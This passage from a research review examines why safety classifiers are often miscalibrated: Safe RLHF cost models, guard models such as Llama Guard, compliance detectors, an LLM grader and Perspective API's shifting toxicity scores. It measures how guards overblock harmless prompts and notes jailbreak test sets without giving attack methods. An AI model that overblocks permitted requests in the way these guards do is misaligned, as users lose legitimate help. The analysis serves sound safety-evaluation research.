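where $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful reply in a pair, $C_l$ is the cost of the other, and $s$ is +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe.

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second fixes the zero point, because it is small when unsafe replies have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. If a safe reply has a cost of −1, its label adds 0.31 to the loss. Adding 3 to every cost would leave the first term unchanged but raise that label's contribution to 2.13. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as one more comparison, between the reply and an imaginary reply exactly on the boundary, with a cost of 0.

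On test data from the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of replies on the correct side of zero and 74.5% of pairs in the correct order. In the next two rounds, it classified about 85% of replies correctly.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as a cutoff, with a cost of at most 0 for every reply. Since this is hard to guarantee for all possible replies, they replaced it with a limit on the average, $E[C]+d\le 0$, where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The scale matters more here because the average depends on how far each cost is from 0. With $d=0$, a set of nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 passes, because the average is −0.1. By human judgement, harmful replies to the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5% over three rounds of training. This is good evidence that the training made the chatbot safer, but it doesn't show that an average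 cost of 0 corresponds to any particular level of harm.

The design is still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the same kind of limit on average learned cost and lists several methods that build on it. One of them, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), replaces this limit with a requirement that the trained model's costs be smaller than a reference model's in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Applying an increasing distortion to the costs doesn't change whether this requirement is met. But meeting it only makes the trained model at least as safe as the reference, which may itself not be safe enough.

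### Do learned limits sit where people intended?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because $K$ replies yield $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. In the paper's example, one safe reply has a cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge a second safe reply more harmful than the first. With five replies there are twice as many comparisons as labels, and the loss is lowest when the second reply has a cost of about 0.1, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe.

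However, Dai and colleagues' published loss includes both labels every time a pair appears, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. At the minimum, $\sigma(C_2)=\sigma(C_1-C_2)$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the first and second replies, so $C_2=C_1/2=-0.45$. The second reply is still scored as safe, so the example doesn't show a flaw in the original method.

Their experiment is more troubling. They took a Safe RLHF chatbot's replies to 1,000 prompts and scored them with both the Safe RLHF cost model and a second model they had trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels. The Safe RLHF model passed 94 replies as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of those. The second model passed 786, and the experts agreed on 714. Since at least 714 replies were safe, the Safe RLHF model rejected at least 628 safe replies. The prompts came from the team's own dataset, which may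 have favoured the second model, but the gap was as wide on XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmless questions in alarming words with harmful requests. There, the same chatbot's replies scored 0.89 out of 1 when humans judged them and 0.07 when the Safe RLHF cost model did.

A misplaced zero or a bad ranking would produce such results, so counts at a single cutoff can't show which is responsible. Pandit and colleagues think the cost model reacts to words instead of meaning, and they show it flagging a refusal that calls an attack "dangerous and unethical". If harmless refusals score above harmful instructions, moving the cutoff won't separate them.

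Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, worry about the opposite error, an estimated average cost that is too low. They point out that a cost model may rank every case correctly and put each one on the correct side of zero, yet still get the average wrong. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to run into further trouble, so a few rare, disastrous runs have far higher costs than the rest. Bradley-Terry training tends to produce a symmetric spread of costs, which can understate those runs and make the average too low.

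Suppose eight of ten runs have a true cost of −1, one has a cost of 1 and one has a cost of 20. The mean is 1.3, which violates a limit of 0. If the model gives the worst run a cost of 3 and gets the others right, the predicted mean is −0.4 and the robot passes.

Li, Ruan and Geng's remedy is to train the model to give unsafe runs a cost above some positive number $\delta$ instead of above 0. They prove that this produces more high costs than the original loss does, and they report that it brought learned limits closer to the true ones in their experiments. But a safe-or-unsafe label does not record whether a run cost 3 or 20, so the right size for $\delta$ has to come from other information.

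A formal guarantee doesn't remove the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) release a trained model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, computed on prompts held back from training, is at most 0. They prove that the chance of releasing a model that breaks this limit is at most a level the user chooses. In 30 trials at a level of 10%, no released model broke the limit.

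Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, deliberately dropping the label terms that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. Adding 5 to all the costs would leave the training loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. Their guarantee therefore concerns the score, but the comparisons don't determine what a score of 0 means. They had GPT-4 compare replies to 100 prompts for harmlessness, and it preferred their model's reply in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 29. This suggests that their model is the safer of the two, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough.

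Another way to anchor the zero is to let annotators reject every reply on offer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a quality score on such choices (here a higher score is better). A reply's score is the log of the odds that an annotator picks it over rejecting everything, so zero marks the point where the two are equally likely. This works only if the training data keep the true share of rejections. Suppose annotators see one reply at a time and reject 80% of them, and a developer rebalances the data to half and half, a common step in machine learning. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score then rises by

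$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.5}{0.8}=\log 4\approx1.39.$$

A reply that should score −1 now scores 0.39 and counts as acceptable, although the ranking is the same as before.

Rho and Lee also show that picking the best candidate can require a correct scale if the system must decide whether the winner is good enough to send. They had a small language model write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. Over 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable winners that scored above zero rose from 104 with one candidate per prompt to 210 with 32. Average quality improved, but more candidates meant more chances for the score to overrate a bad one. Raising the cutoff as the number of candidates grew reduced the 210 to 63.

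### Order across prompts and order within them

When a developer only wants the best of several replies, only the order among replies to the same prompt matters. A correlation computed over all prompts together can be a poor measure of how well a proxy gets that order right. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate replies to each. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded every reply from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the grades with reference scores that came with the data, which are themselves only a proxy for true quality.

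The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 over all replies, but it fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both. The grader picked the best reply for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice among four. It achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give, a measure Landesberg calls recovery.

The pooled correlation is higher mainly because some prompts get better replies than others from every chatbot, and the grader can tell which prompts these are. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The pooled correlation is therefore

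$$r=\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\;r_{\text{within}}\approx0.77\,r_{\text{between}}+0.22\,r_{\text{within}}.$$

With $r_{\text{within}}$ at 0.27, order within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 pooled correlation. With the same variances, a grader that tracked the prompt averages perfectly but ranked the replies to each prompt no better than chance would have a pooled correlation of 0.77 and a recovery of zero.

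Coarse scoring made matters worse, because the grader used only about 20 distinct values and gave both replies the same grade in 67% of pairs. Easy cases can hide these problems. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, but the grader was no better at telling the original four replies apart.

Landesberg repeated the comparison with five other graders on 500 prompts, and the pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five. The gap was not always serious. GPT-5.2 had a pooled correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 0.31, 0.23 and 18.6%.

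Correcting the scale did not help with this problem. Increasing transformations fitted to the reference scores raised the five graders' pooled correlations by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Asking the grader which of two replies was better had mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, it raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four candidates on 100 prompts, its recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% when it graded each reply separately.

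## How large is the error in classifiers and graders already in use?

Some of the clearest evidence on real scores comes from medicine, because researchers can follow patients for years and count how many fall ill. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a systematic review, covers three American calculators of heart risk: two versions of the Framingham score, and the pooled cohort equations, the statin calculator from the earlier example. The three predicted disease equally well, but all of them overestimated risk unless someone had adjusted them to the local population. (The review found few direct comparisons, and results varied widely between studies.)

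The errors can be large. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* applied three published diabetes scores to 1,401 people in an Asian cohort, 7.8% of whom developed the disease over 13 years. The scores predicted that 13.5%, 9.8% and 2.0% would. If a clinic followed up everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, someone with the average predicted risk would be followed up under the first score but not the third. Recalibration lowered the second score's prediction to 8.5%, close to the observed 7.8%, but raised the third's to 16.9%.

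Sometimes the error affects only part of a score's range. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* found that the British heart-risk score QRISK3 overpredicted risk among the people in England with the highest predicted risks, while the predictions of a newer score, QR4, matched observed risk. Yet QR4 had only slightly higher net benefit there, a measure that weighs patients rightly treated against patients treated unnecessarily. This may be because many of the overestimates lie well above the treatment cutoff. If a score puts someone's risk at 40% when it is really 30%, a doctor who treats everyone above 10% will treat that person either way.

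### Guard models and the customary cutoff of 0.5

A guard model is a language model that labels a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. To get a score from it, developers usually compare the raw values $z_u$ and $z_s$ that it assigns to the words "unsafe" and "safe" as possible answers:

$$p(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}.$$

Operators usually block at 0.5, where the two words are equally likely, but the formula doesn't ensure that half of the cases with that score are harmful.

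In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of this, covering nine guards and 12 public test sets. They compared each guard's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts were right, counting a score of 0.1 as 90% confidence in "safe". They left out commercial services, including Google's toxicity rater Perspective API, because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Newer guards have since appeared, so the paper's figures are mainly of historical interest.

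Every guard had an average calibration error above 10%. On requests, the average ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. The guards were usually overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with a confidence of 90% or more.

The error also depended heavily on the text being classified. For the first Llama Guard, it was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests. For Llama Guard 2, it was 5.8% on replies from the chatbot Qwen and 39.4% on replies from another chatbot, Zephyr. A cutoff tested on one chatbot's replies may therefore correspond to a different likelihood of harm in another's.

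WildGuard is a real case of a badly calibrated score that still works at its cutoff. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% but an F1 of 92.8%. F1 combines the two kinds of error at one cutoff:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful cases flagged, $FP$ the number of harmless cases flagged and $FN$ the number of harmful cases missed. With an F1 of 0.928, at most 13.4% of the verdicts can be wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. If nearly all requests with a score of 0.6 are harmful, for example, the score is badly calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.5 still blocks them. A cutoff of 0.7 would let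 them through.

### Where F1 peaks

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark of 21,640 requests and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) varied the cutoff for two guards, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B. For both guards, F1 was highest at a cutoff near 0.1 and fell as the cutoff rose further. Llama Guard 3's mistakes were mostly too lenient. When both the request and the reply were harmful, it passed both as safe 25% of the time.

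Both guards ranked clear cases well, each with an AUPRC of 0.97 on English requests about local topics. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful cases flagged). Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores.

Part of the distance between 0.1 and 0.5 comes from F1 itself, because even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't reach its best F1 at 0.5. The denominator of F1 equals the number of flagged cases plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more case, with a probability $p$ of being harmful, adds $2p$ to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if

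$$p>\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

A calibrated score whose best F1 is 0.8 therefore reaches it at a cutoff of 0.4. A calibrated score would reach its best F1 at a cutoff of 0.1 only if that F1 were about 0.2, and both guards rank cases far too well for that. Their scores seem too low, but by less than comparing 0.1 with 0.5 suggests.

The cutoff with the best F1 may also be unsafe, because F1 treats a missed harmful case and a wrongly blocked harmless one as equally bad. An operator screening for weapon-making instructions would probably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, and would want a lower cutoff than an operator screening for rudeness.

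For a third model, Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, the cutoff made little difference, probably because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Tasawong and colleagues found that all three models often gave extreme scores even to cases that human annotators considered ambiguous. When few cases score between 0.1 and 0.5, moving the cutoff between those values changes few decisions.

### Strong ranking with a poor scale

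*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared newer guards at a cutoff of 0.5. The table shows six of them. AUPRC and F1 are averaged over six test sets, and calibration error over seven. The last column comes from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | Calibration error | Harmless prompts blocked |
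|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.198 | 2.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.119 | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.095 | 5.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.109 | 23.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.088 | 12.1% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best AUPRC of all the guards tested, but three others had a higher average F1. On ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, Qwen3Guard had an AUPRC of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.69, while Nvidia's NemoGuard had a lower AUPRC (0.82) but a higher F1 (0.77). On OpenAI's moderation data, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 ranked cases about equally well (AUPRC of 0.86 and 0.87), but Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.68 and a calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.79 and 0.07 for Llama Guard 3.

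Qwen3Guard's scores seem too high for a cutoff of 0.5, since it blocked a fifth of the harmless prompts. Lek and colleagues ran it in its "strict" mode, which may explain some of the overblocking. ShieldGemma 2B errs in the other direction. On replies from the SafeRLHF dataset, it had an AUPRC of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.26. Unless more than half of its flags were wrong, it caught fewer than one in five harmful replies.

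The table also shows how loosely average calibration error tracks performance at one cutoff. Qwen3Guard has a larger calibration error than Llama Guard 3 but a higher F1, because its better ranking more than makes up for the poorer scale. (LLaDA-Guard, which has the lowest calibration error, is the team's own design.)

A better cutoff would not correct every error, because the request can change a classifier's score for the same reply. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies first with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe requests, Qwen3Guard's average score for the same replies rose by 0.39, and the share it flagged rose by 42 percentage points. A cutoff high enough to pass these replies when the request is unsafe could therefore miss harmful replies to safe requests. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging replies, showed almost no such effect.

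### One cutoff across 20 fields of regulation

Companies also use detectors to check whether a chatbot's output complies with written rules. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audited several of these detectors across 20 fields, including European data protection, American health privacy, cryptocurrency regulation and Reddit's policies.

Their main test of cutoffs used a detector of their own, which reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. They averaged the activations for compliant texts and for violating ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A text's score is its position along that direction. (Their scores rise with compliance; the description here reverses them so that a higher score means a likelier violation.)

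When Sadhu and colleagues built and tested the detector in the same field, its average AUROC was 0.952. When they built it in one field and tested it in another, the average was 0.943, and all 380 combinations scored at least 0.79. The detector therefore still ranked cases well in a new field, but its cutoff sometimes produced far more false alarms than intended. They set the cutoff to flag 5% of compliant cases in the first field, and it flagged a median of 7% in the second. The 95th percentile across combinations was between 26% and 31%, so in about one combination in twenty, the detector would have falsely flagged at least a quarter of compliant cases.

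A simple model shows how a shift between fields could produce such a figure. Suppose scores for compliant cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for violations follow the same distribution 2.33 higher. AUROC is then 0.95, and a cutoff of 1.645 flags 5% of compliant cases. If all scores in a second field are 1 point higher, AUROC within that field is still 0.95, but the same cutoff now flags

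$$P(Z>1.645-1)\approx 26\%$$

of its compliant cases, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If they are 1 point lower instead, there are almost no false alarms, but the share of violations caught falls from about three quarters to under two fifths.

Some of the variation in the audit is due to chance, because the test sets had only 16 to 100 pairs of cases per field. In samples of 100, chance would typically move a 5% rate by a few percentage points, too little to explain 26%. The reported range also covers a subset of 210 combinations that Sadhu and colleagues selected to be robust to small samples.

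With a cutoff midway between the average scores of compliant and violating cases, average accuracy fell only from 90.3% within fields to 88.0% across them, but in the worst combinations it was 55.6%, close to guessing. After the team converted scores to probabilities, the calibration error was 0.023 within fields and 0.156 across them.

Ready-made guards did much worse at their original cutoffs. On the same benchmark, Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 but an F1 of 0.158, because it flagged very few violations. Resetting its cutoff with ten labelled pairs of cases raised F1 to 0.766, and using all the available data raised it to 0.804. WildGuard's F1 rose from 0.124 to 0.691 with ten pairs. Qwen3Guard's cutoff was extremely misplaced for this benchmark, but its developers built it to find harmful content, not breaches of financial or privacy rules. The result shows the risk of using a guard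 for a new purpose, without showing that the cutoff was wrong for its original one.

Resetting a cutoff with only ten pairs can also make performance worse. It lowered the F1 of a general-purpose language model used as a judge from 0.831 to 0.748. The gains also look less impressive when compared with flagging every case. Half of the cases in the benchmark are violations, so flagging all of them gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of only 0.542 after its reset.

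### An AI grader that exaggerates differences

Graders that give marks instead of probabilities can stretch a scale too. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied programs that a decompiler had turned from machine code back into C, a language people can read. The raw result is hard to follow, so Asjad had a language model rewrite it with clearer names and comments. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated raw and rewritten code from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. (A higher mark is better here.)

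A human volunteer rated 20 of the same pairs. For overall usefulness, the human's and the grader's marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, and both preferred the rewritten version in at least 18 pairs. But the human gave raw code an average of 3.00 and rewritten code 4.25, while the grader gave them 1.30 and 4.75. The grader's gap of 3.45 is 2.8 times the human's gap of 1.25, and most of the disagreement is about the raw code.

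| Quality rated | Human's gap | Grader's gap | Ratio | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of names | 2.55 | 3.55 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Clarity of structure | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| Usefulness of comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 2.8 | 0.77 |

The grader exaggerated the difference on all four qualities, but by very different amounts, and the correlation poorly predicts how much. It exaggerated the difference in overall usefulness more than in clarity of structure, although its ranking matched the human's much better on usefulness.

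Suppose a company accepts any code with an overall mark of 3 or more. The average piece of raw code just passes on the human's marks but fails by a wide margin on the grader's. If the relationship between the human's and grader's marks follows a straight line through the two pairs of averages, a 3 from the grader corresponds to about 3.6 from the human, so a company relying on the grader would apply a stricter standard than it intended.

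Even the correlation of 0.77 may have the same weakness as Landesberg's pooled correlations, because telling raw code from rewritten code could account for most of it. If both raters ranked all 20 rewritten pieces above all 20 raw ones, but their rankings within each group were unrelated, Spearman's coefficient would still be about $100/133.25\approx0.75$. Here 133.25 is the variance of the ranks without ties, and 100 is the part that comes from the difference between the groups. The real marks contain many ties, so the grader may do better within each group than this example assumes.

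The evidence on the size of the gap is also thin. It rests on one volunteer with no reverse-engineering experience, who gave the same mark only 25% of the time when rating four of the pairs again. Asjad notes that neither the human nor the grader is a validated instrument, though the grader's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs. The comparison shows that the two use the scale differently, but not whose marks are closer to the code's real usefulness.

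### Human labels are proxies too

Most of these studies treat a human label as the true outcome, but people often disagree about what counts as harmful. In SEA-SafeguardBench, four annotators judged each request and reply about culturally sensitive behaviour. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others unsafe. SEA-SafeguardBench labelled an item "sensitive" when there was no clear majority. Because the guards classify items only as safe or harmful, it counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive replies as harmful.

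That choice affects where the best cutoff appears to be. If the team had counted sensitive requests as harmful, a guard that scored them at 0.3 would have needed a lower cutoff, even with the same guard and the same requests. The choice may also affect measures of ranking. ShieldGemma 9B's AUPRC on English requests was 0.97 for local topics with clear intent and 0.52 for this more disputed material. Some of the drop may only reflect a smaller share of cases labeled harmful, which lowers AUPRC by itself.

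A detector can also predict labels well for the wrong reason. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each text, leaving only the description of what happened, their detector's AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. It was apparently responding to whether the conduct seemed wrong in general. They then wrote cases in which the same conduct broke one version of a rule and complied with another, and the detector did no better than chance. Even with a well-placed cutoff, results on the original benchmark would not have shown that the detector could tell whether a text broke the given rule.

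Medicine has this problem too, although its outcomes are easier to observe. The developers of heart disease risk scores differ on which illnesses count as heart disease. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* tested three scores against all three developers' definitions. Among men, the European score SCORE2 slightly overestimated risk under two of the definitions, including its own, and underestimated it under the third. The same treatment cutoff was therefore too low under the first two definitions and too high under the third.

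## What happened to cutoffs when Perspective API was retrained?

Perspective API is a free tool for rating comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score from 0 to 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult and threat. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In 2021 Jigsaw reported that the API was handling 500 million requests a day, and the gaming platform FACEIT was using the toxicity score to warn or ban players.

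Jigsaw often retrained the model behind the scores, but it gave users no version numbers and did not announce every update. The same cutoff could therefore start to flag different comments without the user knowing. The service closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help in moving to another tool.

### What a score of 0.5 meant

Jigsaw tried to keep the scale steady by passing the model's raw outputs through isotonic regression, which fits a rising, step-shaped curve from outputs to observed frequencies. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) understood the main purpose to be keeping 0.8 useful as a moderation cutoff when the model changed. Coral's comment software for news sites used 0.8 as its default, according to its product guide, *Toxic Comments*.

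The reference data for this step were half toxic and half harmless, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. A score of 0.5 therefore marks a comment that is as likely to be toxic as not, but only where half of all comments are toxic. Suppose the true share on a website is $\pi$, and that scores are spread among its toxic comments, and among its harmless ones, as they were in the reference data. By Bayes' rule, the probability $p$ that a comment with score $s$ is toxic then satisfies

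$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If one comment in ten is toxic, a comment that scores 0.5 has a 10% chance of being toxic, one that scores 0.7 has a 21% chance, and one that scores 0.8 has a 31% chance.

Vidgen and colleagues found a gap of about this size in tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 election. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.899, but a tweet scored 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic. They sampled 1,000 tweets evenly across the range of scores, so the average score was about 0.5, but each of the five annotators called only 12 to 103 of them toxic. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective about content it rated 90% likely to be toxic.

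Researchers who study language models nevertheless settled on a cutoff of 0.5. The convention comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Samuel Gehman and colleagues published in 2020 to test whether language models continue a text with something toxic. They counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5, and later studies kept the rule so their results would be comparable. Other researchers used 0.7, often without reporting it. The choice can matter a good deal. Vidgen and colleagues found that one candidate, Ivan Lewis, had received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two above 0.8.

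### The same texts, scored twice

RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Gehman and colleagues chose 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, using scores from before September 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş et al., 2023) rescored the same texts with Perspective in February 2023.

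| Toxicity score of the full sentence | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A cutoff of 0.5 would have blocked half of the sentences in 2020 but only a quarter in 2023. A cutoff of 0.75 would have blocked a quarter in 2020 and about 5% in 2023. If the new version had kept the sentences in the same order, a score of 0.5 in 2023 would correspond to 0.75 in 2020, and an operator would have had to lower the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.25 to keep blocking the same half.

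The prompts alone show a similar fall. The number scoring above 0.5 dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average score dropped from 0.29 to 0.19. About 10,000 prompts fell from above the cutoff to below it, and 232 rose above it. The published paper reports this as a 49% reduction in toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts above work out to 46%.

The other attributes shifted too, by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues measured each shift with the Wasserstein distance, here the average gap between old and new scores after sorting each set and pairing the scores by rank. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.189 for threat and 0.046 for flirtation. A platform with cutoffs on several attributes would have needed a separate correction for each.

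### Benchmarks that mixed old and new scores

HELM, a Stanford benchmark, ranks language models on many tests, including one that uses RealToxicityPrompts. Each model writes five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and Perspective scores them. The main result is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that score above 0.5. HELM added models at different times and did not rescore the earlier ones, so its table compared scores from different versions of Perspective.

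In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101 but dropped three places because other models passed it. Results for recently added models did not change, which suggests that mixing scores from different dates caused much of the reshuffling.

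The shifts in rank make the problem look larger than it was in absolute terms. Many models had nearly the same toxic fraction, so a fall of 0.017 was enough to move text-curie-001 up 12 places. The models with the lowest toxicity kept their places near the top. (Most of these came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked.)

A second way of mixing old and new scores made models look safer than they were by the new standard. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many sorted the prompts by their 2020 scores but scored new continuations with the current version. Their "toxic" group then included thousands of prompts that the current version rated as non-toxic, which presumably draw milder continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts.

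Even results published only a few months earlier went out of date. The paper on UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, reported an expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) of 33.2%. On rescoring, the same continuations gave 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. Relative to the other methods in the comparison, UDDIA now looked more toxic than before, and another method, DAPT, looked less toxic.

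### A change detected in May 2022

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) estimated what share of comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube was toxic in each week of 2022. In May, an update to Perspective caused it to return much lower scores for many comments.

Wu and Resnick also had human labels for 3,460 comments from August 2021. Five crowdworkers judged each comment using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the majority decided the label. Wu and Resnick fitted one calibration curve to the old version's scores and another to the new version's. At any given score, the probability of toxicity was higher under the new version. An operator who left the cutoff at 0.5 was therefore requiring a higher probability of toxicity before blocking a comment, and letting through some comments that the old version would have blocked.

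Both calibration curves lay entirely below the diagonal, so under either version fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic. The new version's curve was closer to the diagonal, and in that sense the new version was better calibrated. But if an operator had chosen a cutoff to suit the old version and kept using it, retraining would have put that cutoff in the wrong place.

Wu and Resnick then compared ways of estimating the weekly share of toxic comments. The simplest is to average the raw scores as if they were probabilities. Another is to convert each score to a probability with the calibration curve, then average the probabilities. The second method can still work after the API version changes. To see why, suppose 1,000 comments fall into two groups.

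| Group | Toxic comments | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 comments | 40 (5%) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 200 comments | 60 (30%) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The true share of toxic comments is 10%. Averaging raw scores gives 28% with the old version and 16% with the new one, and the number of comments above 0.5 falls from 200 to none. The old version's calibration curve converts scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to probabilities of 5% and 30%, and the new version's curve converts 0.1 and 0.4 to the same probabilities, so both versions give an estimate of 10%. Fitting the new curve requires no new labels, because the new version can rescore the comments that people have already judged.

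The real estimates behaved much like this. Estimates based on raw scores dropped abruptly in May 2022 and were far too high before and after the drop. Estimates based on the calibration curves rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter. Nobody knows the true weekly shares, but Wu and Resnick argue that a large, lasting change in how people wrote was unlikely to coincide with the update.

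A third method's estimate also dropped sharply, even though it too used the labelled comments. The method assumes that the distribution of scores among toxic comments, and among harmless ones, stays the same from one period to the next, so it treats any general fall in scores as a fall in the number of toxic comments. The reliability of an estimate therefore depended on what the method assumed would stay fixed, as well as on the use of labels.

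A comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter, so one curve would not have worked for all three platforms either.

### Did the scale change, or the order?

Retraining also changed the order in which the API ranked prompts, since 232 crossed the cutoff upwards while others crossed downwards. If the order had stayed the same, prompts could have crossed in only one direction. Among the extreme cases that Pozzobon and colleagues list, a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt containing an obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The new version evidently corrected some plain mistakes, many of them involving foreign names or technical terms.

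These cases don't show how much of the shift came from prompts changing order. Each prompt that crossed the cutoff upwards used to score lower than each one that crossed downwards and now scores higher, which makes at least 2.3 million reversed pairs. But 99,000 prompts form about 4.9 billion pairs, so the counts are compatible with a Kendall correlation of 0.999 between the old and new scores, and thus with an almost pure change of scale.

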